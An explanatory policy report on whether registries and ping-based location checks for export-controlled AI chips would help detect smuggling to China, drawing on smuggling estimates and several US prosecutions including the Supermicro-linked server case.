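# How Much Chip Tracking Would Help Detect Smuggled AI Chips

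## What is chip diversion, and what would tracking add?

AI chip diversion is the movement of an export-controlled AI chip to a place, owner or use that its export authorization does not allow. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still moved large numbers of them there, mostly through third countries and with the help of companies that conceal the real buyer. Legislators and researchers have proposed chip tracking as a way to find these chips. Tracking combines a registry, which records who owns each chip and where it is supposed to be, with location checks that test where the chip actually is. How much this would help depends on how smugglers obtain chips and on what enforcement agencies can already see.

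### The chips and the rules

The controls apply to processors that companies use in data centers to train and run AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and its A100, H100 and B200 models appear often in smuggling cases. Since October 2023, the National Law Review explains, the rules have covered any chip that exceeds a threshold for either total performance or "performance density", which is roughly performance per unit of chip area. Regulators added the density threshold to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips into a system as powerful as one built from restricted chips. A controlled chip is an AI chip, or a server containing one, that needs a US license for export to certain countries or buyers.

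The list of countries and buyers that require a license keeps changing. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the newest rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a license for China and the other countries in three US country groups, one of which consists of countries under a US arms embargo. They also need one to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips are going to a data center in Malaysia. On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the license requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because the Bureau considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Buyers in those five countries with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.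 The policy for China itself loosened a little in January 2026, when the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

The export rules depend on ownership as well as location. If a Chinese parent company secretly owns the buyer, a chip can be in the city listed on its paperwork and still be diverted, and no location check would detect that.

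The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. It can impose civil penalties itself, but criminal cases go to the Justice Department, which indicts suspects and seeks the extradition of those abroad. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that foreign resellers are also liable under US law, because the controls still apply to the goods after a sale. Nvidia and the server makers are liable for what a reseller does only if they had "knowledge" that it meant to divert the chips, although under BIS guidance a seller must ask questions when it sees red flags and may not deliberately avoid finding out.

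### How a chip leaves the legal chain

An AI chip usually changes hands several times before anyone uses it. Nvidia designs it, and a contract manufacturer outside the United States makes it. A server maker such as Supermicro, Dell or Lenovo then installs it in a server with several other AI chips. Some large customers buy directly from Nvidia or the server maker. Otherwise, the server goes to one of a few big distributors (Avellar and Grunewald name TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics), then to one of many small resellers around the world, and then to a user.

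In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner (2026) that smugglers can easily exploit this trade for two reasons. The chips are made abroad, so US officers have few chances to notice or stop a shipment, and every sale along the chain gives smugglers another opening.

Smugglers usually buy chips through a front company, which buys them in its own name to conceal the real buyer. Many front companies are shell companies, with little or no business of their own. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes two routes that CNAS researchers consider most likely. In the first, shell companies buy modest quantities from resellers in third countries and send the chips on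 to China. In the second, smugglers set up a real cloud company that rents out computing power, and use it to order large volumes directly from server makers or chip designers. They put some of the chips in the company's own data center and send the rest to China. The cloud company is much harder to spot at the point of sale because it has an obvious reason to want thousands of chips.

Either way, the goods usually pass through a third country to hide their destination, which is called transshipment. Erich Grunewald, a researcher on AI chip policy, said in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that a company in Malaysia or a similar country imports the chips legally, somebody relabels them and ships them to China, and the company then disappears. CNAS mentions chips labeled as tea and toys. The smugglers' risk falls sharply once the chips arrive,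 because selling them is not a crime in China.

Some of this traffic shows up in ordinary trade data. *Covert Compute* (2026), by C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of about $270,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server. C4ADS could count only shipments whose records explicitly mentioned the chips, so its method finds careless smugglers and small shipments but misses servers declared as other goods, such as toys.

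### How many chips

Nobody has a count of smuggled chips, and the published totals all come from statistical models that extrapolate from known cases. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was still denying in 2025 that there was any evidence of diversion, but by December 2026 he was telling senators that he believed it was happening (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

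CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its researchers ran Monte Carlo simulations, which draw a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculate the total, and repeat this many times to produce a range. The quantities included the number of front companies on each route and the size of their orders, taken from press reports where possible. As a rough comparison, the researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers claimed to have a total stock equal to around 100,000 H100s, which is broadly similar to the median estimate, but CNAS calls the sellers' figures patchy and probably unreliable.

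*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates in two ways how much AI computing power was smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The first estimate starts from chips leaving legitimate channels. Epoch AI listed the publicly alleged cases, discounted them for false or exaggerated allegations, and scaled up the result to account for undiscovered cases. The second starts from the Chinese black market, multiplying the number of vendors by the volume each one sells and adding chips that never pass through a vendor. The results are in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power in which a newer chip such as the B200 counts as more than one. The median was about 530,000 for the first estimate and about 700,000 for the second. Combining the two, with more weight on the first, gave 660,000, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The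 combined estimate would be around a third of China's total AI computing power.

In actual chips, Epoch AI's median for the two years is 466,000. This is probably the source of the "over 450,000" that Tavenner cites and that now circulates in policy debate. Epoch AI also compared its numbers with those of CNAS and of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy:

| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | Both years |
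|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |

*Medians, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.*

The three medians are fairly close, but their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure for 2024 forward, and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS, including the range for the number of vendors in 2024. A mistake in CNAS's assumptions would affect all three estimates.

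The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that has been detected. Epoch AI assumes a detection rate between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25 (a note to the report puts the upper end at 60). For any given number of known chips, a rate of 10 percent implies a total eight times as large as a rate of 80 percent. The median is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may or may not resemble chip smuggling. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in all the alleged diversions in Epoch AI's table: the servers in an indictment of people linked to Supermicro, and some 50,000 chips that seem to be missing from the data centers of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Courts have not ruled on most of these allegations, and Epoch AI allows that none of the missing Megaspeed chips may have reached China.

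Even the low end of the range, about 211,000 chips in two years, is a lot of hardware to lose. But nobody can use these numbers to work out what fraction of diversion current methods catch, because that fraction is one of the assumptions behind them. CNAS gives this as one reason to track chips. Location data would replace part of the guesswork with observations.

### What BIS can see today

According to Feldgoise, BIS finds potential diversion through trade and license data, intelligence from other agencies, tips from industry, voluntary self-disclosures by companies, and end-use checks. In an end-use check, government officers visit a site to confirm that the declared user has the exported item and is using it as declared.

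These sources have led to Justice Department indictments, but they all provide less information after the first sale. BIS can read the shipment details that exporters must file electronically before a shipment leaves, and it can consult license applications, which list quantities and end users. Avellar and Grunewald observe that such records show how much a customer has received over time, not what is in the building today. BIS also often had no application to consult for ordinary sales to independent companies in Malaysia or Singapore before November 2026, because the country rules did not require a license for them. Resales are even harder to follow, and CNAS has proposed that BIS require a notification whenever a controlled chip is re-exported or changes owner. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers, in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip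 Smuggling?*, that BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the initial export.

Intelligence and tips can reveal what happens to chips after the first sale, but only where someone is watching or talking. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report from the same year that US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they thought likely to be diverted. A hidden device can also follow a crate through a port, but only if officers already suspect the crate, and a device in the packaging can't show where the servers go after someone unpacks them.

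### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would give BIS a standing record to check chips against. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that an entry might include a unique identifier (such as the serial number), the company that bought the chip, and the country or site of deployment. These entries are only declarations, so the registry becomes useful when an inspector finds a chip with a known serial number in the wrong hands, or when someone tests the declared location.

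There are many ways to run that test. An inspector can visit the data center and read serial numbers, direct a video tour remotely, or demand at short notice that the owner mail back a randomly chosen chip. Operators can run software that keeps an inventory of their machines; Nvidia has deployed its Fleet Intelligence product to help detect smuggling, according to *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). The remaining methods estimate a chip's position from signals. Satellite positioning (GPS) is precise, but its signals penetrate data centers poorly, and IAPS cites researchers who built a device for about $200 that fakes them. Network-based methods infer a position from internet addresses, cell towers or nearby wireless networks, all of which a determined owner can imitate.

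Ping-based location verification measures how long a chip's signed reply takes to reach a trusted server, which sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from that server. CSET's researchers consider only this method and physical inspection good enough at present.

The server, whose location is known, sends the chip a fresh challenge. The chip signs it with a cryptographic key built into the hardware and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and because the challenge is new each time, an owner cannot play back an old answer. The server records the time between sending and receiving. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second, or 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds, the greatest possible distance in kilometers is

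D = 200 × T

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a valid reply after 10 milliseconds. That leaves at most 5 milliseconds for the signal to travel each way, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Shenzhen, the center of China's electronics trade, is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore. A reply from there would take 26 milliseconds even through a straight cable with no processing time at the other end, so the chip is not in Shenzhen. A cautious verifier could allow for a faster link, such as radio, by using the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometers per second. This raises the limit to 1,500 kilometers, which still rules out Shenzhen.

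A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one may only mean that the traffic took an indirect route, as internet traffic usually does. IAPS gives the example of a packet from Moscow to New York, about 7,500 kilometers in a straight line, which might travel through Stockholm and Munich and cover 11,050 kilometers. If the reply in Singapore took 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,000 kilometers away. It might be in Shenzhen, or in a Malaysian data center with an indirect connection.

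A fast reply also doesn't reveal a chip's exact location. The area within 1,000 kilometers of Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur, only about 300 kilometers away, and parts of Indonesia and Thailand. IAPS therefore distinguishes between finding a chip anywhere on Earth, which is hard, and showing that it is outside a restricted country, which is easier. Ping-based verification suits the easier task. It would do much less to police the November 2026 rule within Southeast Asia, where a chip licensed for Singapore might move to an unlicensed buyer across the border without changing its reply time enough to reveal the move.

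### From signal to penalty

Feldgoise expects location checks to give BIS leads and to force smugglers to spend money on evasion. But Avellar and Grunewald stress that such methods only detect violations and do not enforce anything by themselves. Five steps separate a diverted chip from any consequence for the smuggler, and a case can fail at any of them.

Suppose a reseller in Kuala Lumpur sells a server to a shell company, which sends it to Shenzhen. To detect this, a tracking scheme must first cover the server's chips. They need an entry in a registry or some arrangement for checks, and for ping-based verification they also need hardware and software that can sign a reply. A requirement that applied only to new exports would miss the hundreds of thousands of chips that have probably already reached China.

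Next, the chips have to respond to a ping from the trusted server. They cannot do this in a crate or a warehouse, and Avellar and Grunewald list shipping and storage as a blind spot of the method. The chips can first respond when someone in Shenzhen powers up the server containing them and connects it to a network that the trusted server can reach. If the new owner never does this, the chips will not respond. IAPS counts a missing response as a reason for a regulator to be suspicious, but a missing response does not show where the chips are.

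Someone must then notice that the reply, or the lack of one, does not match the record, and tell BIS. The chipmaker may well be the one running the checks, so an alert would involve its own product and perhaps its own customer. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make location verification mandatory.

A registry could then help investigators a good deal in establishing what happened, because they could trace an identified chip to its first buyer and, if the entries are up to date, to later owners. CNAS sees this as a main attraction of the technology, since officials would learn which chips had been diverted and which exporters and intermediaries had handled them. If a shell company bought the chip, though, the records may lead only to a firm that no longer exists.

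The last step is to impose a consequence on those responsible. BIS can fine them, and the Justice Department can prosecute them if it can reach them. If neither is possible, a supplier that knows about the missing server can still refuse their next order.

The chance that the whole sequence succeeds is the product of the chances that each step succeeds. For illustration, if each of the five steps worked 80 percent of the time, the whole sequence would work about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If one step worked only 10 percent of the time, no improvement to the others could raise the total above 10 percent. A cheaper or more accurate location check therefore adds little if nobody follows up on the alerts.

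This arithmetic is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats each chip separately. Feldgoise describes the aim of enforcement as disrupting large smuggling rings, since preventing all smuggling is impossible. Investigators do not need an alert from every chip to do that. One server that responds from the wrong country can expose a company that bought a thousand, along with its earlier orders. Epoch AI uses similar reasoning to justify a higher detection rate for chip smuggling than for some other illicit trades. But the chips in a large scheme also tend to be hidden together. An operator who knows about the checks will keep the whole cluster off the outside network, so none of its chips will provide location data.

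## Would tracking have caught the prosecuted shell-company sales?

US prosecutors have accused several small companies and their owners of buying AI chips and sending them to China. Enough is public about four of these cases to trace the chips and assess what a registry or a location check would have shown. The buyers were a real-estate company in Tampa, an exporter near Los Angeles, a shell company outside Houston, and a man who said he represented a company in Thailand. The Houston-area company and its owner have pleaded guilty. The charges in the other three cases, and against two more men in the Houston investigation, are allegations.

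Investigators found all four schemes without chip tracking. The cases can therefore help show whether tracking would have exposed a scheme sooner, but they are little help in estimating how many unnoticed schemes it would find, which may be most of its value. The schemes are also small compared with the estimated total. At roughly $270,000 for an eight-chip server, the $160 million in the Houston case would buy about 4,700 chips, or 1 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors have brought larger cases. *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) concerns servers worth more than $300 million, and *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports a guilty plea in the $2.5 billion scheme linked to Supermicro.

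### The four cases

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens And Chinese Nationals Arrested For Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li used their Tampa, Florida, company, Janford Realtor, as a front to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The company never took part in a real-estate transaction. Brian Raymond allegedly supplied chips through his own electronics company in Alabama. Prosecutors also charged Jing Chen, who lived in Tampa on a student visa. Fortune (2025) reports from the indictment that Ho, Li and Chen looked for customers in China, then placed orders through Janford and a second US company. The group received more than $3.89 million by wire from China. None of them applied for an export license, and prosecutors say they lied about where the chips were going.

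The alleged conspiracy ran from September 2023 to November 2025 and included four attempted exports. The first two took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s. Agents arrested all four defendants in November 2025. The Department did not say in its announcement how investigators had found the scheme.

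The Los Angeles-area case lasted longer and involved many more shipments. Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang ran ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California, founded shortly after the first chip controls took effect in October 2022. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, they exported chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China without a license between then and July 2025. The BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China* mentions H100s, and Manufacturing Digital's *Two Charged With Exporting NVIDIA AI Chips to China* adds the GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card.

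ALX sent a shipment in December 2024, and at least 20 before it, to shipping companies and freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. Freight forwarders arrange transport for other people's goods and have no use for AI chips. Companies in Hong Kong and China, rather than the recipients, paid ALX. One Chinese company paid $1 million in January 2024. Prosecutors say ALX also falsely labeled the December 2024 shipment, which contained chips that needed a license for export to China.

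The investigators built much of this case from export records, business records and company websites. They then searched the ALX office and seized the defendants' phones, where they found messages about shipping through Malaysia to evade the controls. Agents took both defendants into custody in August 2025. Neither entered a plea at the first hearing, and the court scheduled their arraignment for September 11.

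In Operation Gatekeeper, the Houston investigation, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Click2Houston (2025) describes Hao Global as a shell company based in the suburb of Sugar Land. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the court set his sentencing for February 18, 2026.

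*Criminal Complaint*, by BIS agent O'Neill (2025), gives more detail about an unnamed Houston company that is evidently Hao Global. The company bought at least $60 million of chips from a large US technology company, using money that came partly from a Hong Kong logistics firm and partly through front companies. Shipping records showed chips going to China through Singapore and Malaysia, but CyberScoop reports that the declared destinations included Malaysia and Thailand. It also reports that Hsu and his company allegedly falsified bills of lading, which list the cargo a carrier has taken on board.

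O'Neill's complaint alleges that Fanyue Gong, a New York businessman, hired workers to visit warehouses and cover the Nvidia trademark and barcodes with labels reading "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented brand. A New York shipping company then declared goods to US customs as "adapter modules" that needed no license and were bound for an air freight facility near Toronto. The filings named as exporter a Colorado company whose address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company.

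Ordinary investigative work exposed the network. In February 2025, BIS seized a shipment of chip boards in Atlanta with false shipping information. On May 10, a representative of a logistics company told agents that 14 pallets of Nvidia products were in a New Jersey warehouse and 26 more were on the way. An undercover agent watched the relabeling on May 12, and BIS detained the goods on May 13. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025) values them at about $30.3 million. The people waiting for the chips assumed the undercover agent had stolen them, and paid him $1 million to get them back.

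Fox's complaint accuses Benlin Yuan, the head of a Virginia IT company, of organizing the inspectors who checked the goods before the payment. The Wire China reports that Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty. Their trial was due to start on June 15, 2026, but Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reports that the judge postponed it without setting a new date. He had ordered prosecutors to hand over White House communications about the decision to let Nvidia sell H200s to some Chinese customers. Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reports that he later dropped that demand.

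The Thailand scheme apparently failed before any chips moved. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* alleges that three defendants tried to buy chips from a Californian hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand. The Washington Times (2026) names them as Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong, Matthew Kelly of New York State and Tommy Shad English of Atlanta, and dates the start of the alleged conspiracy to about May 2023.

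English placed the order in October 2023, claiming to act for a Thai company. It covered 750 servers worth about $170 million, 600 of which contained controlled chips, according to Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed*. He signed statements that the equipment was not for China. Nvidia told the trade publication CRN that the buyers tried several times to pass its customer checks but failed, and got no chips from it (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). Prosecutors unsealed the charges in March 2026, when all three men were in custody.

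Some of these cases may have progressed. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports guilty pleas, judgments and one decision excluding key evidence across five prosecutions, including those in Tampa and Houston, but does not identify which cases involved the judgments or the excluded evidence.

### Which chips could have sent a signal?

Only chips that reached somebody who could switch them on could have answered a location check.

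In the Florida case, a location check could have found at most the 400 A100s in China, because the ten supercomputers and the 50 H200s never got there. In the Thailand case, it apparently could have found none. All of ALX's shipments, at least 21, left the United States, and prosecutors allege that the goods were for China, but they have not published a count of the chips.

The Houston figures are harder to split into completed and attempted exports because the $160 million covers both. The government seized chips worth more than $50 million across the whole operation, including the $30.3 million in New Jersey. If every seized chip belonged to the $160 million, about $110 million worth was exported, or around 3,300 chips at the server price above. The real figure could be higher, since Hsu may not have bought all of the seized chips. The few papers agents found in the New Jersey warehouse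 pointed to a buyer in Australia and a retailer in Massachusetts.

Even these numbers are upper limits on the chips that could have responded. Prosecutors can show from shipping records that a chip went to China, but that doesn't prove that anyone installed it there or connected it to an outside network.

### Would a registry have flagged the buyers?

No chip registry existed at the time of these sales, so we can only infer whether tracking would have caught them. We assume, generously, that every controlled chip had a registry entry from the day it left the factory.

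The registry would have had to cover sales inside the United States. Janford was a Florida company that allegedly got chips from a company in Alabama, and Hao Global was a Texas company that bought from a US supplier. Such sales are not exports, so they need no export license and leave no export record. If the registry covered only openly exported chips, both companies could have bought chips without appearing in it and then shipped them abroad as something else. Including domestic sales would close this gap, but the registry would then also cover many American buyers who don't intend to export anything.

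If domestic sales had been included, some entries would have looked strange. Hao Global's $60 million of purchases from one supplier would be about 1,800 chips at the server price. A company with that many AI chips needs a data center, and an official who asked for its address would have had good reason to ask more questions. A real-estate company buying hundreds of AI chips would have raised similar questions. ALX might have been harder to spot as a buyer, because a company that says it exports electronics has an obvious reason to buy and resell chips. Its customers would have been easier to flag, since an entry listing a Singaporean freight forwarder as the final user would have been obviously wrong.

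But somebody has to look at the entries, and the people supplying them can lie. O'Neill alleges that the smuggling network said its purchases were for customers in the US or in countries such as Taiwan or Thailand. It would presumably have made the same claims in a registry. Hsu could also have given the address of a large commercial data center, where so many companies rent space that one more tenant would not seem unusual. Catching that lie requires a visit, a call to the data center or a location check.

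Resales are harder for a registry to track than first purchases, because a resale is recorded only if the buyer or seller reports it. If the allegations against Raymond, the seller in the Florida case, are true, he was part of the conspiracy and could have left the chips registered to his own Alabama electronics company, a much more plausible owner than Janford. The registry would then have shown nothing wrong until a chip was found somewhere else or the company had to prove that it still had the chips.

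A registry would have been more useful once investigators had the chips. The agents in New Jersey found 40 pallets' worth of equipment with only an invoice and, in discarded packaging, two bills of lading. The invoice was for 100 H200s that an Australian company had supposedly bought for use in Australia. The new labels covered the original barcodes, and BIS could not identify the part or model of 23 of the boards. The buyers' inspectors carried a better record, an inventory listing 91 H200 boards, which matched BIS's count.

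If agents could have read each chip's identity electronically, a paper label would not have hidden it. They could have looked up the first buyer of every board within hours and asked each buyer what had happened to the boards. That might have led them to other straw purchasers and to earlier orders by the same people. It would also have led them to people within reach of US courts, since Ho, Li, Hsu, Geng and Yang all lived in the United States and ran their companies themselves. The people behind a shell company abroad are not always within reach.

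The registry would also help now that the United States allows some H200 sales to China. When Hsu was shipping H200s in early 2025, any H200 in Shenzhen was there illegally. Today, a location check that found one there would not by itself show a violation, because Nvidia might have sold it to an approved customer. Telling smuggled chips from legally sold ones would require a record of which chips went to which customers.

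### When would a location check have shown a mismatch?

The Edge Singapore reports that Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican head of the House Select Committee on China, cited the Florida case as a reason to require location verification. The case only partly supports his argument.

The location check would have been easy for chips declared to be in Florida. A chip there would reply to a trusted server in Tampa within a few milliseconds. Shenzhen is about 14,000 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least 140 milliseconds, even over a perfectly straight cable. The slow reply alone wouldn't prove that the chip was in China, but a fast reply to a second server in Hong Kong could.

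A location check would have had little time to stop the second export. The two completed exports were at most four months apart, in a period that began in October 2024. In that time, the first batch would have had to travel through Southeast Asia, reach a customer, be installed in a server and connect to a network. Somebody would then have had to notice the mismatch, tell BIS and identify Janford before the second batch left. This is possible, but everyone involved would have had to respond quickly. A location check could have stopped at most the second batch, because law enforcement stopped the third and fourth exports anyway.

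A deadline for chips to report from their declared site could have produced an earlier warning. If the deadline were 60 days after sale, for example, a batch that Janford bought in October would have been overdue in December, wherever it was and whether or not anyone had switched it on. But an honest buyer whose data center was behind schedule would also have missed it.

Location checks would have had the best chance of helping in the ALX case, because ALX made many shipments over a long period. Prosecutors have not given the date of each shipment, but suppose ALX spread 21 evenly from October 2022 to December 2024, or about one every 1.3 months. If it took three months from the first shipment for a location check to show a chip in China and for BIS to act, three shipments would already have gone, and the other 18 could have been stopped. Five would have gone with a six-month delay and ten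 with a one-year delay, which would still leave 11 that could have been stopped.

These figures assume that at least one early chip connected to a network that a trusted server could reach, and that the early shipments contained chips covered by the scheme. If ALX began with RTX 4090s, which Nvidia sells to consumers, a scheme designed for data-center chips might not have covered them.

In the Houston case, Hsu's exports began in October 2024 at the earliest, and BIS seized the Atlanta shipment in February 2025. A location check would have had to flag the chips within about four months to detect the scheme sooner than BIS's existing methods did. There might have been more time to detect the wider network, since both BIS agents trace the Hong Kong logistics firm's part in the conspiracy back to at least November 2023. If a location check had shown that a chip from one of those early shipments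 was in China, investigators could have learned about the firm's suppliers almost a year before Hsu started buying.

Alerts from the chips might not have stopped the purchases right away, however. Hao Global arranged to pick up more chips from its supplier on March 14, 2025, about a month after the Atlanta seizure. Agents may have let the trade continue to gather evidence, or they may not yet have linked the seizure to the purchases. Either way, the scheme continued for three months after that early lead, and an alert from a chip would have been one more lead of the same kind.

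### What could the sellers have found out?

The Thailand order is the only one of the four in which a seller's own checks seem to have worked. Nvidia has an interest in calling its checks effective, but the charges are consistent with its account. Prosecutors allege that the men conspired to get the servers, but do not claim in their announcement that they succeeded. Tracking could have added very little, because there were no chips in China to locate and a registry could at most have shown that the Thai company had no history of running large numbers of chips.

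A know-your-customer check comes before the sale, so it can prevent even the first shipment. A location check or a record of who bought the chip can do that only if somebody reviews the buyer before delivery. The supplier that sold $60 million of chips to Hao Global could have asked where the company would run them, who its customers were and where its money came from. Prosecutors have not published what the supplier asked.

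These checks depend, though, on what the seller knows and wants. Raymond allegedly knew what Janford was doing, so requiring him to investigate his customer would have achieved nothing. Only the company that sold him the chips could have asked a useful question, and his electronics business would have looked genuine to it. In the ALX case, the most suspicious fact was that companies in China and Hong Kong paid for goods addressed to forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. ALX's bank could see the payments and its shipping agents could see the addresses, but a chip supplier may have seen neither.

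Government files also already held some of the evidence. The New York shipping company began declaring "adapter" shipments in March 2025 and left the field for the export-control code blank. Agents looked up those declarations in May, after finding the warehouse. A registry would have had the same weakness if officials had consulted it only after a tip.

The table gives the earliest point at which each method could have produced a useful signal.

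| Case and status | Registry | Location check | Know-your-customer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Janford Realtor:** four people charged; allegations | *At purchase, if the seller reported it: a real-estate company with hundreds of AI chips* | *After the first of two completed exports, so late 2024 at the earliest; nothing from the two stopped exports* | *At purchase, but the alleged supplier was part of the scheme* |
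| **ALX Solutions:** two people charged; allegations | *At the first export: freight forwarders listed as final users* | *After the first of at least 21 shipments, perhaps in early 2023* | *At purchase, if the supplier asked who the final users were* |
| **Hao Global:** company and owner pleaded guilty; two other men deny related charges | *At purchase: a shell company with no data center of its own* | *Late 2024 for Hsu's chips, possibly earlier for the wider network; nothing from seized chips* | *At purchase, if the supplier asked where the chips would run* |
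| **Thailand order:** three people charged; allegations | *At the order, if officials reviewed it: a buyer with no record of running many chips* | *Never, because no chips appear to have shipped* | After the October 2023 order: Nvidia says the buyers failed its checks |

*Entries in italics are inference. The entry in ordinary type rests on Nvidia's statement.*

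## Would tracking have caught the large server schemes?

The largest chip-smuggling indictment so far concerns about 200 times as many chips as the Tampa case. It also involves people who worked for the company that made the servers and who allegedly showed inspectors thousands of fake ones. All of this makes it a harder test for tracking than the shell-company sales.

### The alleged scheme

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of the server maker Supermicro, Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Sun was an outside broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which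 prosecutors identify only as Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use.

Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, which sent them on to Company-1. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China, though no one had a license to send them there.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this equals about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, or enough to fill about 10,000 eight-chip servers. Prosecutors allege that "most" of Company-1's servers went to China, but they give a dollar figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth went there. Epoch AI's model assumes that between half and all of the servers went to China.

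A customer this large was easy to notice. Fortune (2026) reports from the charges that it became one of Supermicro's 15 biggest buyers, and The Wire China (2026) calculates that it provided one in every 20 dollars of Supermicro's revenue from 2024 to 2025. Supermicro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits as the orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarizes the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors say Chang also arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-center space for its purchases.

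Supermicro is not a defendant. In a letter to stakeholders, Supermicro (2026) called itself a victim of schemes that "deceived both federal authorities and our internal compliance team".

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls. Constantin reports that the court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Patel (2026) reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Chang is still at large.

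On December 8, 2026, prosecutors unsealed the new charges described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The charges add as a defendant Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive who allegedly used his companies to hide orders for customers in China and for Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Shao is a fugitive too.

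### Three ways to check a warehouse

Inspectors normally check whether a buyer still has its servers by comparing a list of serial numbers with the labels on the machines. The alleged scheme exploited the fact that a label can be separated from its machine. While the real servers were in China, the conspirators filled Company-1's warehouses with thousands of non-working physical copies. Supermicro audited one warehouse in August 2025, and the conspirators allegedly reused some of the copies for a Commerce Department end-use check that December. Before the December check, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker putting serial-number stickers on the copies and their boxes.

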